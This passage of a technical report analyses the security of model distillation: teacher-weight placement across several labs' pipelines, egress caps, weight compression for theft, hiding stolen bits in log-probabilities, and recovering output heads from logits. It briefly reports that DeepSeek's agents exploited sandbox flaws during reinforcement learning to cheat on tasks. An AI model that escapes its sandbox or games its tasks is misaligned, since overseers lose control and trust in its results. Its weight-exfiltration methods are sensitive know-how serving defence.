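The fourth step is quick because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. The student writes one token at a time, so a 30,000-token answer takes 30,000 successive passes through the model. The teacher has the whole answer and can score all its positions together, a process engineers call prefill. It also scores finished answers while the student is still writing others. In Xiaomi's deployments, the teachers added almost no measurable running time.

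Ma and colleagues justify this design for engineering reasons, saying it keeps the training loop simple and avoids waiting for the teacher. A security team would want the same scoring interface. A developer could put the services inside a weight enclave without changing the training method, because the trainer already receives only numbers.

Limiting the teacher's signal to one log-probability per token seems to have done little harm to the student's performance. In an experiment with 30-billion-weight models, Xiaomi trained three teachers, one each for maths, following instructions and software engineering. The student closed an average of 94% of the gap between its starting scores and its teachers' scores with one log-probability per token, compared with 91% with the teacher's top 64 tokens. Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-weight model, and the student beat its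 teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

Miles, a training system from the developer RadixArk, offers the same arrangement as an option. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a separate server that scores each finished answer, and the scores go to the trainer with the text. A tag on each prompt can select one of several teachers. The teacher may have a different design from the student or be too big to load beside it. It only has to divide text into tokens the same way, because the server scores the student's own tokens.

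### A teacher inside the training system

Miles also lets a developer load the teacher into the student's training program, which then passes each batch through the teacher before updating the student. This works only if both models have the same architecture. Miles offers the top-*k* version, which gives the student more information, only with a separate server.

This arrangement is also the most exposed. Miles lets researchers supply their own code for the loss and several other parts of training by naming the code in a setting. Code that runs in the same program as the teacher can usually read the teacher's weights, so a researcher who is allowed to change the loss function can probably copy the teacher. An attacker who corrupts a library the trainer uses has the same opportunity.

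*DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that DeepSeek built to handle many teachers in one run. The system keeps all the teachers' weights in shared central storage. When it needs a teacher, it loads that teacher's weights and splits them across many accelerators to save memory. It runs the student's text through the teacher and stores the final hidden states in a central buffer. During the training step, it fetches those states and the teacher's output head. It sorts the examples by teacher so that each output head loads only once per batch and an accelerator never holds two at once.

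The distillation job must therefore be able to read every teacher in full. An attacker who takes over the job can copy the weight files directly, without having to get past an interface. Splitting the weights across accelerators doesn't prevent this, because the same job controls all the pieces.

DeepSeek also logs the student's answers, including unfinished ones. Its scheduler can interrupt any job on the cluster at any time, so the generation service logs each token as the student generates it. When an interruption occurs, the service also saves the KV cache, the intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing it.

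The company's later model used many more teachers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports more than 40 in the last stage of training, with architectures that may differ from one another and from the student's. The best teacher for a subject may come from an earlier stage of development, and engineers may change which teachers are active while the job is running. DeepSeek therefore can't move a specialist to offline storage as soon as it has finished training.

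Code that the student writes is another possible route to the weights. To train a model as an agent, DeepSeek lets it run commands in sandboxes, isolated environments that work alongside the training cluster. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, some agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in a file-system driver and in AppArmor, a Linux component that restricts what programs can do. DeepSeek describes these agents as cheating on their tasks or breaking their environments by accident, rather than looking for weights. Even so, a program that escapes its sandbox could do more damage on a system where the training job can read the weights of 40 teachers than on one where the job can only request scores from a service.

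### Exporting only the output head

Reflection's design exposes less of the teacher. Its 501-billion-weight model, Beam, learned from two teachers, one trained for reasoning and agent work and the other for helpful and safe conversation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the system sends the teacher's hidden states to the trainer, which rebuilds the logits using a frozen copy of each teacher's output head. The trainer therefore has to hold the last matrix of each teacher, while most of the teacher can stay on other machines.

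To save memory, the trainer rebuilds the logits for only a small group of positions at a time. Reflection found that this took roughly as long as estimating the loss from one sampled token per position.

| System | Where the teacher's weights are during the student's training | What can read them | What the pipeline stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5* | Not disclosed; the student's trainer doesn't need them | The job that computes the probabilities | A few probabilities per position |
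| Ma and colleagues | In a separate service for each teacher | The service | Not described; scores go to the trainer |
| *Miles v0.1*, separate server | On the server | The server | Student checkpoints |
| *Miles v0.1*, shared program | In the trainer's memory | The trainer and any code plugged into it | Student checkpoints |
| *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | In central storage and, when needed, on the accelerators | The distillation job | Teachers' weights, hidden states and logs of the student's text |
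| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Outside the trainer, except for the output heads | The teacher's machines; the trainer reads the output heads | Student checkpoints and records of each run |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The third column is inferred from how each system works, because the companies describe data flows but not permissions.

### Why engineers load the weights anyway

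Xiaomi's services added little time, so the full-vocabulary loss is a better reason than speed to put the teacher next to the student. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a service would have to return more than 100,000 numbers for every token of text. DeepSeek found that volume prohibitive across all its teachers, even when it wrote the numbers to disk. Hidden states are much smaller, but computing the loss from them also requires the teacher's output head.

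Reflection had another reason to use the full vocabulary. To avoid strange text, its student samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. Scoring only the sampled token therefore gives no direct comparison between student and teacher on the excluded tokens. The full-vocabulary loss includes those tokens at every position. Reflection compared the two methods on running time, so its comparison doesn't show how much better the student became.

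A teacher service that answers quickly has to keep its model loaded, so 40 of them would occupy enough accelerators for 40 models even when most were idle. DeepSeek avoids this by loading each teacher only when the job needs it. The student's trainer doesn't have to read the teachers' files to get the same saving. One protected service could load the teachers in turn and return scores, but a developer would have to build it.

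DeepSeek and Reflection also publish the weights of their finished models. Their designs show what engineers find convenient when secrecy is not a priority. A company that keeps its flagship model's weights secret may accept a less convenient design.

A service has limits beyond the missing probabilities, and Ma and colleagues ran into one that matters for distilling a large model into a small one. They replaced their maths teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model about eight times the student's size. The student diverged from the new teacher about five times as much as from the original (0.19 per token compared with 0.04). The original teacher came from the same starting checkpoint as the student, so the two already gave similar probabilities.

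| Maths teacher | Scores sent for each token | Score on the AIME 2025 maths competition |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | | 45.4% |
| Specialist from the student's own starting checkpoint | One | 51.5% |
| Specialist from the student's own starting checkpoint | Top 64 | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | One | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Top 64 | 0.9% |

The stronger teacher gave no useful improvement, and the student that received more information per token collapsed. Xiaomi didn't test the full vocabulary here, so raw access to the teacher might still have helped. But the differences between the two models contributed to the problem at least as much as how much information the teacher passed per token.

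Reflection reduced that distance before it started scoring. It first trained the student on the two teachers' training examples and on text sampled from the teachers, and it found this text important for reaching their level later. The student was still weaker than both teachers after this stage, and on-policy distillation closed most of the gap. An ordinary sampling interface can supply the text for the first stage, so a developer whose teacher is very different from the student could begin with text and move on to scores without exporting any weights. However, these reports don't show that scores alone would have been enough for Beam's second stage.

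### Copies of the student

On-policy distillation can spread the student's weights more widely than the teacher's. The machines that generate the text need the student's latest weights and are often separate from the machines that train the student. By default, Miles sends these machines new weights after every training step. RadixArk timed these updates with Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model, on two groups of 32 machines, and its faster method cut each update from 53 seconds to 7.

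The connection between the trainer and the machines that generate text has to carry a whole model in seconds, so it can't have an egress cap tight enough to prevent theft. If the student is worth protecting, the trainer and those machines therefore need to be in the same protected zone. The teacher can be outside that zone, since only text and scores need to pass between it and the zone in a design like Xiaomi's.

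Miles can also send updates through shared storage. The trainer writes only the bytes that have changed since the last version, and each machine that generates text uses them to patch its own copy of the student. Checksums catch errors before a machine uses the patched copy. But anyone who has the original model and can read this storage can rebuild the later versions whose updates remain there, without logging in to the trainer.

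Reflection copies weights directly from the trainer's memory instead of writing a file for each update, but the student still ends up on many machines. The reinforcement-learning system on which Reflection built its distillation pipeline had a configured capacity of up to 8,576 GPUs for running models, compared with 1,920 for training them. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same accelerators alternate between generating text and training. This removes the need for a second fleet, but DeepSeek still has to send the teachers' outputs to those accelerators.

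### Who runs the teacher and who owns the student

There is little public evidence about the people who work on the teacher and the student. Ma and colleagues give the clearest account of how the work is divided. A team for each subject can train its own teacher, choose its own data and settings, and restart after a failure without delaying the others. The finished teachers then go into the shared distillation run. Working independently doesn't necessarily restrict what the teams can read.

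All the teachers start from the same checkpoint, so each team's training jobs need access to it. Xiaomi also tested a second round in which new teachers started from the combined student, so the student's weights go back to the subject teams. The two rounds required eight complete models: the starting checkpoint, three teachers, the first student, two new teachers and the second student. Each is worth stealing, and routine backups would add more copies.

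With separate services, each subject team could keep its teacher's weights and let the student's team only send text and receive scores. An attacker who stole that permission could query the teacher but not copy its weights. With central storage, each team hands over its weights, and whoever controls the distillation job can read all of them. Xiaomi's design would allow teams to keep their weights separate, but the company doesn't say which team runs its scoring services, so it is unclear whether they do.

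Author lists give only a hint of how many kinds of people work on distillation. Nine of the 13 authors on Ma and colleagues' paper have a university affiliation, and the first author did the work as an intern at Xiaomi. The list doesn't show who held access credentials, and an intern who designs a loss function may never have permission to open a checkpoint. But it does suggest that a developer can't assume distillation will stay within a small group of permanent staff. A scoring interface would let interns and university researchers do much of this work without handling the teacher's files.

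### Distillation across companies

Amazon sells distillation to outside customers, who have no right to the teacher's weights. In *Amazon Nova distillation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the customer supplies at least 100 prompts and chooses Nova Pro or Nova Premier as the teacher. A job sends the prompts to the teacher through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and collects the answers. AWS recommends running this job on a machine without AI accelerators, which can work because the teacher runs elsewhere.

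The job places the resulting training data in an Amazon cloud storage area that AWS calls an escrow bucket. The customer gets 50 random samples to check and a file giving the location of the rest. A second job then trains a smaller Nova model on the data, and AWS keeps model weights in restricted-access storage that it manages. The customer can make a student without receiving the teacher's weights, but the choice of method is narrow because AWS supports only training on the teacher's text with this data.

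The customer's side has much looser controls. The guide's example creates a single role with full access to Bedrock and the account's storage. The role can also use any encryption key the account permits and pass roles to other services. The example network lets the job send data to any address. Bedrock also needs a bucket in the customer's account for its output, so the escrow bucket may not hold the only copy of the teacher's answers. An attacker who took over the role would not get the teacher's weights, but could read the customer's prompts and any of the teacher's answers stored in the customer's account.

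In March 2026, The Information reported that Apple has "complete access" to Google's Gemini "in its own data center facilities" and can use it to produce smaller models, including some that run on Apple's devices. According to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), an account of the same report, Apple has Gemini perform tasks and explain its reasoning, then trains smaller models on the answers and reasoning traces.

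Apple has since confirmed the distillation but not the details of its access to Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that when Apple announced its new models in June, its vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Apple built most of them for its own chips and runs the most capable one on NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud. Where these students run is little evidence of where the teacher ran during their training.

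The method that MacRumors describes needs only generated text, which Gemini could supply through an interface even if it ran on a computer in Apple's building. The public reporting doesn't settle whether "complete access" means that Apple can read the weights or that it can send Gemini as many requests as it likes. If Apple holds readable weights, Google depends on another company's staff, buildings and software to protect its flagship model. If Apple can use the model only through an interface, the arrangement is closer to Amazon's, with the teacher's hardware on the customer's premises.

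## Does the traffic of distillation fit through a rate-limited boundary?

A limit on outgoing data can prevent theft of the teacher's weights while allowing distillation only if the outputs used for distillation total much less data than the weights.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier AI developers, has published a detailed design for such a limit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of the group's requirements, which are meant to stop attacks by the most capable states.

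### The egress cap and the assumption behind it

Under the draft, each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to count as covered. Any system that trains a covered model, runs it or studies its internals has to be in the weight enclave. The enclave is part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Staff and less sensitive software operate in the larger network and send requests to the enclave.

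Hardware at the enclave's boundary enforces the egress cap, so the cap still works if an undetected intruder controls the computers inside. Developers have to set it low enough that stealing the model would take impractically long. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure in their draft and list the exact thresholds among their open questions.

The cap depends on their stated assumption that "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If that isn't true, the developer needs other controls. Their two suggestions for keeping the traffic small are to put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never reaches the boundary, and to shrink outputs before they leave, for example by removing the model's reasoning and sending only the answer. Removing the reasoning works for an internal chatbot, but not for a student that is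 supposed to learn from the teacher's reasoning traces.

### How much the teacher has to send

The table is based on a hypothetical teacher with one trillion weights stored at one byte each, which makes a 1 TB file. Each of its hidden states contains 8,192 numbers, and its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The table assumes two bytes for each log-probability, logit or hidden-state number and four bytes for each token ID. An entry in a top-64 list therefore takes six bytes, for an ID and a log-probability.

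| What leaves the enclave | Bytes per token | For 10 billion tokens | For 10 trillion tokens | Time to send 10 billion tokens at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One log-probability | 2 | 20 GB | 20 TB | 20 days |
| Text, as token IDs | 4 | 40 GB | 40 TB | 40 days |
| Top 64 tokens with log-probabilities | 384 | 3.84 TB | 3,840 TB | 10.5 years |
| Final hidden state | 16,384 | 164 TB | 164,000 TB | About 450 years |
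| All logits | 256,000 | 2,560 TB | 2.56 million TB | About 7,000 years |

Ten billion tokens would cover about 333,000 answers of 30,000 tokens each, which is plausibly enough to teach new skills to an already trained student model. Training a model from scratch takes on the order of ten trillion tokens.

Only two of the ten combinations of format and token count take up less space than the teacher's weights. At 10 billion tokens, single log-probabilities come to 2% of the size of the weights and text comes to 4%. The top-64 lists are almost four times as large as the weights, the hidden states 164 times and the full logits 2,560 times. At 10 trillion tokens, even single log-probabilities come to 20 times the size of the weights. Full logits exceed the size of the weights after 3.9 million tokens, or about 130 long answers.

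The draft's assumption therefore holds for a modest run that uses text or single scores, but fails for more detailed outputs. Some of the methods described earlier fall in between. Ghita and Desai's student models did well with 15 tokens per position, which would take 90 bytes per position, or 900 GB for the smaller run. In on-policy distillation, the teacher doesn't have to send IDs for tokens the student has already specified. Meng and colleagues' method needs at most 17 log-probabilities per position, or 340 GB in total. Oh and colleagues' method, in which the teacher scores the written token and the student's top five, would need about 120 GB.

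Distillation text is smaller than the teacher's weights, but a cap slow enough to protect the weights also delays the text. At 1 GB a day, ten billion tokens of text would take 40 days to leave the enclave, and the whole teacher would take 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. RAND's example of a much stricter cap, 1% of the weights a year, would allow only 10 GB a year for this teacher, so the same text would take four years. Other users of the enclave would need part of the same allowance, so a distillation team couldn't count on all of it.

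### How far a thief can shrink the weights

The thief may not have to take the full 1 TB. Developers compress models to run efficiently, usually to no less than a quarter of their original size. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen file doesn't have to run until it has been repaired. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much further.

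Their method cuts each layer's weights into small groups. A clustering algorithm finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. For each group, the compressed file stores only the number of the codebook entry that matches it best. The method then subtracts the match from the original weights and compresses what remains in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebooks and trains the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage from compression.

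Brown and colleagues compressed the 1.5-billion-weight model Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the model. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same repair training did no better than guessing, so the recovered model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

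At 1.15 bits per weight, the hypothetical teacher would shrink sevenfold, from 1 TB to 144 GB. Qwen2 shrinks about fourteenfold because it starts at 16 bits per weight, while the teacher starts at 8. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, the thief would need 144 days instead of 1,000.

The shorter time also greatly improves the thief's chance of finishing undetected. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the attack each day, which gives

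chance of success = (1 − *p*)<sup>days needed</sup>

If *p* is 1%, the thief has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of stealing the uncompressed teacher and a nearly 1 in 4 chance of stealing the compressed one. Assuming a constant daily probability is a simplification, because a defender might find an intruder in the first week or never. The estimate still shows why a developer should base its cap on the compressed size.

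Larger models may compress even better. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits each with little error, and they suggest 160-fold compression may be possible. At that ratio, the hypothetical teacher would fit into 12.5 GB, less than the 20 GB of single log-probabilities for the smaller run, and the draft standard's assumption would be false for every row of the table.

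This result is much weaker than the one for Qwen2-1.5B because it measures how close the compressed weights were to the originals, which doesn't establish that a repaired 70-billion-weight model would work. In a test that did measure performance, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2 scored 48.5 on MMLU at 1.52 bits per weight with the new method and 34.0 with a leading conventional method, though the researchers repaired this model with only 50 million tokens. The figure of 144 GB for a trillion-weight model is also inexact, since it comes from a model more than 600 times smaller.

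Brown and colleagues also tried defences, including one that makes weights harder to compress. They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The watermark takes few resources to add and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

### How far a developer can shrink the text

Compression helps the defender as well. The method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* requires the sender and receiver to have the same small language model. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and an arithmetic coder gives likelier tokens shorter codes. A token with a 50% probability takes one bit. In the coffee example, "mug" would take about one bit and "violin" about 11. The receiver's copy of the model makes the same predictions, so the receiver can recover the exact text.

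The researchers measured the result against a baseline that treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. On real conversations with chatbots, a general model reduced the text to 18% of the baseline size. Adding a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained on one topic, reduced it to 9%. Choosing the adapter automatically from the prompt reduced it to 10%.

The baseline for the hypothetical teacher is 17 bits per token, which is enough to give each of 128,000 tokens its own ID. Storing the IDs at 17 bits instead of four bytes cuts the text of the smaller run from 40 GB to 21 GB. The best compression ratio reduces it to 1.9 GB. If the developer keeps the same 40-day schedule, it can lower the cap from 1 GB a day to 48 MB a day.

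| Cap | Text for 10 billion tokens | Teacher at 1 TB | Teacher at 144 GB | Teacher at 12.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a day, text sent as four-byte IDs | 40 days | 2.7 years | 144 days | 13 days |
| 48 MB a day, text compressed | 40 days | 57 years | 8 years | 9 months |

Even if both sides compress as well as these experiments suggest, the developer still has the advantage when the distillation data is text. The teacher is 25 times as large as the text before compression and 75 times as large after it. If the speculative 12.5 GB figure is right, the teacher is still more than six times as large as the text, and a developer would have nine months to notice the theft.

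A run of 10 trillion tokens would not fit through the boundary even with compression, because the compressed text would still come to 1.9 TB, about 13 times the size of the compressed teacher. The experiments covered only text, so their compression ratios don't apply to stored probabilities or hidden states.

Compression works only if the two copies of the small model produce exactly the same probabilities. Different hardware or batch sizes can cause small numerical differences, and one mismatch can spoil the rest of the message. Compression also helps an attacker steal the teacher's text. If the cap stays at 1 GB a day, an attacker can get about five billion compressed tokens through it daily, compared with 250 million as four-byte IDs. The developer therefore gains security only by lowering the cap after it starts compressing.

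A developer can shrink the data further by letting the text change. When the researchers asked a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the compressed answers were about 3% of the baseline size. That would reduce the smaller run to about 0.6 GB. But the rewrites were roughly a quarter of the original length, so a student model trained on them would get much less of the teacher's working. The researchers checked whether the answers stayed correct, not whether a student can learn as much from them.

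Its most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, and the large model answers them. Depending on the test, the small model corrected 7% to 72% of the problems it had got wrong and the large model could solve. Much of that improvement didn't come from the large model. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the small model corrected 23% of such problems when the large model answered the questions and 19% when it answered them itself. The method is designed for answering users' questions, and the study didn't use it to train a student model.

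### Hiding weights in the permitted traffic

A developer that wants the top 64 tokens could raise the cap and rely on inspecting the traffic instead. Sending 3.84 TB in 40 days would require a cap of 96 GB a day, at which a thief could extract the compressed teacher in a day and a half. The inspection would have to detect weights disguised as ordinary outputs.

Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over a server that answers customers and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to fake accounts. With internal distillation, the attacker would not need fake accounts, because the student's trainer already expects an enormous stream of data from the teacher.

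More detailed outputs also leave more room to hide stolen data. Suppose the thief replaces the last two bits of each 16-bit log-probability with bits of the stolen file. Each number changes only slightly, so the student may still train normally. With one log-probability per token, the smaller run would carry only 2.5 GB of hidden data. With 64 per token, it would carry 160 GB, enough for the whole compressed teacher. Hidden states would carry 10 TB in just the last bit of each number, ten times the size of the uncompressed teacher.

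The defender could recompute a sample of the outputs on a trusted machine and compare them with the originals. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that works with the company's live models and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic has also begun signing all of its internal token traffic, which lets the receiving system detect changes made in transit. Recomputation would be harder to use for checking probabilities, because the numerical differences that interfere with text compression may make two untampered computations disagree in the last few bits, where a thief would hide data. Rounding every number before it leaves the enclave would remove most of that space, but the rounding has to happen on a machine that the thief doesn't control.

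### Training the student inside the enclave

If the trainer is inside the enclave, it can use all of the teacher's logits without sending them across the boundary. Only the finished student model has to leave. A student with 30 billion weights at one byte each is a 30 GB file, however much text it trained on.

For small runs, sending text may take less data than sending the student. Compressed text for 10 billion tokens takes up 1.9 GB, far less than the student. The text reaches the student's size at about 157 billion tokens, and at 10 trillion tokens it is 64 times as large. Training inside the enclave is therefore the only one of these remedies that suits distillation from scratch and the only one that allows full logits at any realistic scale.

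Training the student inside the enclave also puts much more software and hardware next to the teacher. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues want an enclave to run only the minimum of software, all of it tested and cryptographically signed, and they ban interactive coding inside it. A researcher who wanted to try a new loss function would first have to get the code approved. Code that the student writes while learning to act as an agent is especially risky, since DeepSeek's agents exploited flaws in their sandboxes. Thiergart and colleagues would run AI-written experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments. A student could train inside the enclave and send its commands out to one of these environments, since commands and their results are mostly short.

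Each enclave must also be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Google's practice of training across several data centres would not fit these rules without major changes. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives that staff carry between sites. A developer could move the teacher's probabilities to a student in a second enclave this way, but a drive big enough for the 3.84 TB of top-64 lists could also hold three complete copies of the teacher.

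Exporting students raises the same problem. At 1 GB a day, a 30 GB student would use the entire allowance for a month, so a developer would be tempted to exempt finished students from the cap. Thirty-three such exports would total 990 GB, almost the size of the teacher, and a team that exported a checkpoint every day would reach that total in just over a month. The compressed teacher would fit into five exports, or into one at 0.1 bits per weight.

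The developer therefore has to control the number and content of exports. The draft already requires two people to approve sensitive operations on covered models, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A developer could apply the same rule to student models and set a yearly limit on the total size of exported files. It could also test checkpoints inside the enclave, so that only the final version has to leave.

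The enclave could check the content of each file by loading it and confirming that it runs and performs like the student that the training job produced. A file packed with the teacher's compressed weights would fail, so the thief would have to hide data inside a working student. One bit in each of the student's 30 billion weights would carry 3.75 GB. The compressed teacher would then need 39 exports, which would make a limit on the number of exports useful. As with log-probabilities, the developer could overwrite or round off the last bits just before export. These checks would not catch a student made by pruning the teacher, because that file legitimately contains some of the teacher's weights.

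If the student is a covered model, it has to stay in an enclave too, with a cap set for its much smaller size.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" along with more than 100 other new measures. The company described the bandwidth controls as more experimental than the rest and gives few numbers for them. Like the SL5 draft's cap, they rely on the large size of the weights. Unusual traffic can trigger a block.

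At that point, the limits were still higher than Anthropic wanted, but it expected that "over time" they would make it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had already brought another benefit by forcing staff to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. A developer that distils would have to do the same for its transfer sets before choosing a sensible cap.

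Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cautiously claims that the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It says Anthropic's protections don't cover state-backed attackers specifically targeting the company, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. The engineers who run a distillation job next to the teacher could be among those insiders.

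The egress limits were still on a list of ten security measures in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the limits work. The summary also relays an argument that theft will become more tempting as developers make their models harder for outsiders to distil through the ordinary interface.

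Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have permanent access to systems that hold weights. Blocking by default restricts where data can go, but it doesn't cap how much can leave through an approved connection. A trainer outside the cluster would need such a connection, which would still need its own egress cap.

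Anthropic has been less sure about full isolation. In its May 2026 roadmap, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it had done less work on physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". That would be enough for a teacher that only writes text or returns scores. To distil with full logits, Anthropic would also have to move the student's trainer and training data into the isolated environment.

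## What do logits and hidden states reveal about the teacher's weights?

An egress cap stops a thief from copying out the teacher's weights in bulk, but the teacher's ordinary outputs can still reveal some of the weights used to compute them. With enough full sets of logits, an outsider can reconstruct the output head, the last of the teacher's many layers. No published method recovers the layers below from a large language model's logits.

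### Why logits carry a trace of the output head

In symbols, the teacher's logits *z* are its output head *W* times its hidden state *h*:

*z* = *W* *h*

The matrix *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in *h*. The length of *h* is the model's width, *d*. Suppose the toy model in the coffee example has a width of 2, and its hidden state after "She poured the coffee into a" is (2, 1).

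| Next token | Row of the output head | Calculation | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 | 4.0 |
| cup | (1.6, 0.5) | 1.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 | 3.7 |
| glass | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 | 2.0 |
| thermos | (1.0, −0.5) | 1.0 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| violin | (−1.0, −1.0) | −1.0 × 2 − 1.0 × 1 | −3.0 |

The five logits depend on only the two numbers in the hidden state. A different sentence changes the hidden state but not the output head, so every set of five logits is a weighted sum of the same two columns of the output head. The logits therefore always lie on one plane in a five-dimensional space. In a teacher with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logits lie in an 8,192-dimensional subspace of a 128,000-dimensional space.

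Someone who collects full logits at many positions can work out the teacher's output head, which is part of its weights. Anyone who already has the output head can work out the hidden state at a single position from a limited number of log-probabilities, but this reveals no new weights.

### Recovering the output head from many full sets of logits

In the toy model, two unrelated sets of logits fix the plane, and every later set is a combination of those two. In a real model, new sets stop adding anything after the first *d*, so counting them reveals the width. The same data gives the output head, but only up to a change of basis. For any invertible *d*-by-*d* matrix *G*,

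*W* *h* = (*W* *G*)(*G*⁻¹ *h*)

An output head *W* *G* with suitably altered hidden states produces exactly the same logits as *W* with the original hidden states, so an outsider can't tell from the logits which version the teacher uses.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this works on commercial models. They recovered the output heads of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, for less than $20. They also found the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and estimated that recovering its whole output head would cost under $2,000. They chose not to recover that head, to protect OpenAI's weights. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

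The public interfaces returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, but they also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Customers could use this to recover log-probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary, a few tokens at a time. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They spent less than $1,000 collecting nearly 6,000 distributions from GPT-3.5 Turbo. From these they estimated a width of 4,600 to 4,650, which they took to be too high because of corrupted outputs. Their best guess was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two. Models of that width tend to use around 7 billion weights per token, so the width is also a clue to the model's size.

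A student's trainer that receives full logits doesn't need any such workaround. The number of sets of logits in one 30,000-token answer is more than three times the hypothetical teacher's width, and the number in a 10-billion-token run is over a million times the width. An egress cap doesn't help much either, because 8,192 sets take up only 2.1 GB, or about two days' traffic at 1 GB a day. A developer should assume that anyone who can read the full logits can obtain the output head up to a change of basis.

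An output head with 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns has about 1.05 billion weights, only 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. A thief who recovers it can convert hidden states into logits, but would still need the other 99.9% of the weights to produce the hidden states. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though they thought it might help with later attacks.

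Finlayson and colleagues found that each model's subspace is distinctive enough to identify the model from a single full set of logits. A developer that finds stolen logits could therefore also use the leak to check whether they came from its teacher.

### Why stored top-*k* lists are safer than a flexible scoring service

Collecting many log-probabilities isn't enough on its own to expose the output head. At one log-probability per token, a run of 10 billion tokens returns about ten times as many numbers as the output head contains, but each number comes from a different hidden state that the thief doesn't know. If each position supplies no more than *d* log-probabilities, almost any output head could have produced them from some suitable hidden state, so the method that works on full logits can't identify the real one.

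This protection disappears if a caller can query the same position repeatedly. If a scoring interface accepts any text, a caller can score "mug", then "cup", then "violin" after the same opening words, and eventually work through the vocabulary. This is faster if the interface lets the caller name the tokens to score, as some on-policy methods require. A stored top-*k* list prevents this because the caller can't choose the tokens.

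Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how many scores a customer can get for one prompt, so that the total stays below the width. They saw serious drawbacks for a public service, which would have to store every customer's queries, raising privacy problems, and pool them across accounts in case one attacker used many. An internal service has far fewer callers, all known, and an honest training job has little reason to score thousands of different tokens at one position. A developer could therefore impose this limit internally with almost no effect on the student.

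Top-*k* lists leave much of the teacher's distribution unknown. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far apart two distributions can be and still fit the same list. Total variation distance, the measure used, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a 0.6-billion-weight teacher and a list of 20 tokens, the maximum distance averaged 0.908 if the interface returned logits and 0.176 if it returned log-probabilities. Log-probabilities reduce the distance because they show exactly how much probability the list leaves out.

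These figures apply to one position at a time, under worst-case assumptions about the hidden tokens. They are also weak evidence of how well the teacher's capabilities are protected. In the same study, students recovered 12% of the teacher's added maths skill from top-*k* lists, 56% from full logits and 96% from generated text.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on as few as 100 examples could identify attributes of a model's input from just its top 20 logits with better-than-chance accuracy. Deleting confidential prompts from a transfer set may therefore leave some of their information in the logits.

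### Recovering a hidden state from *d* + 1 log-probabilities

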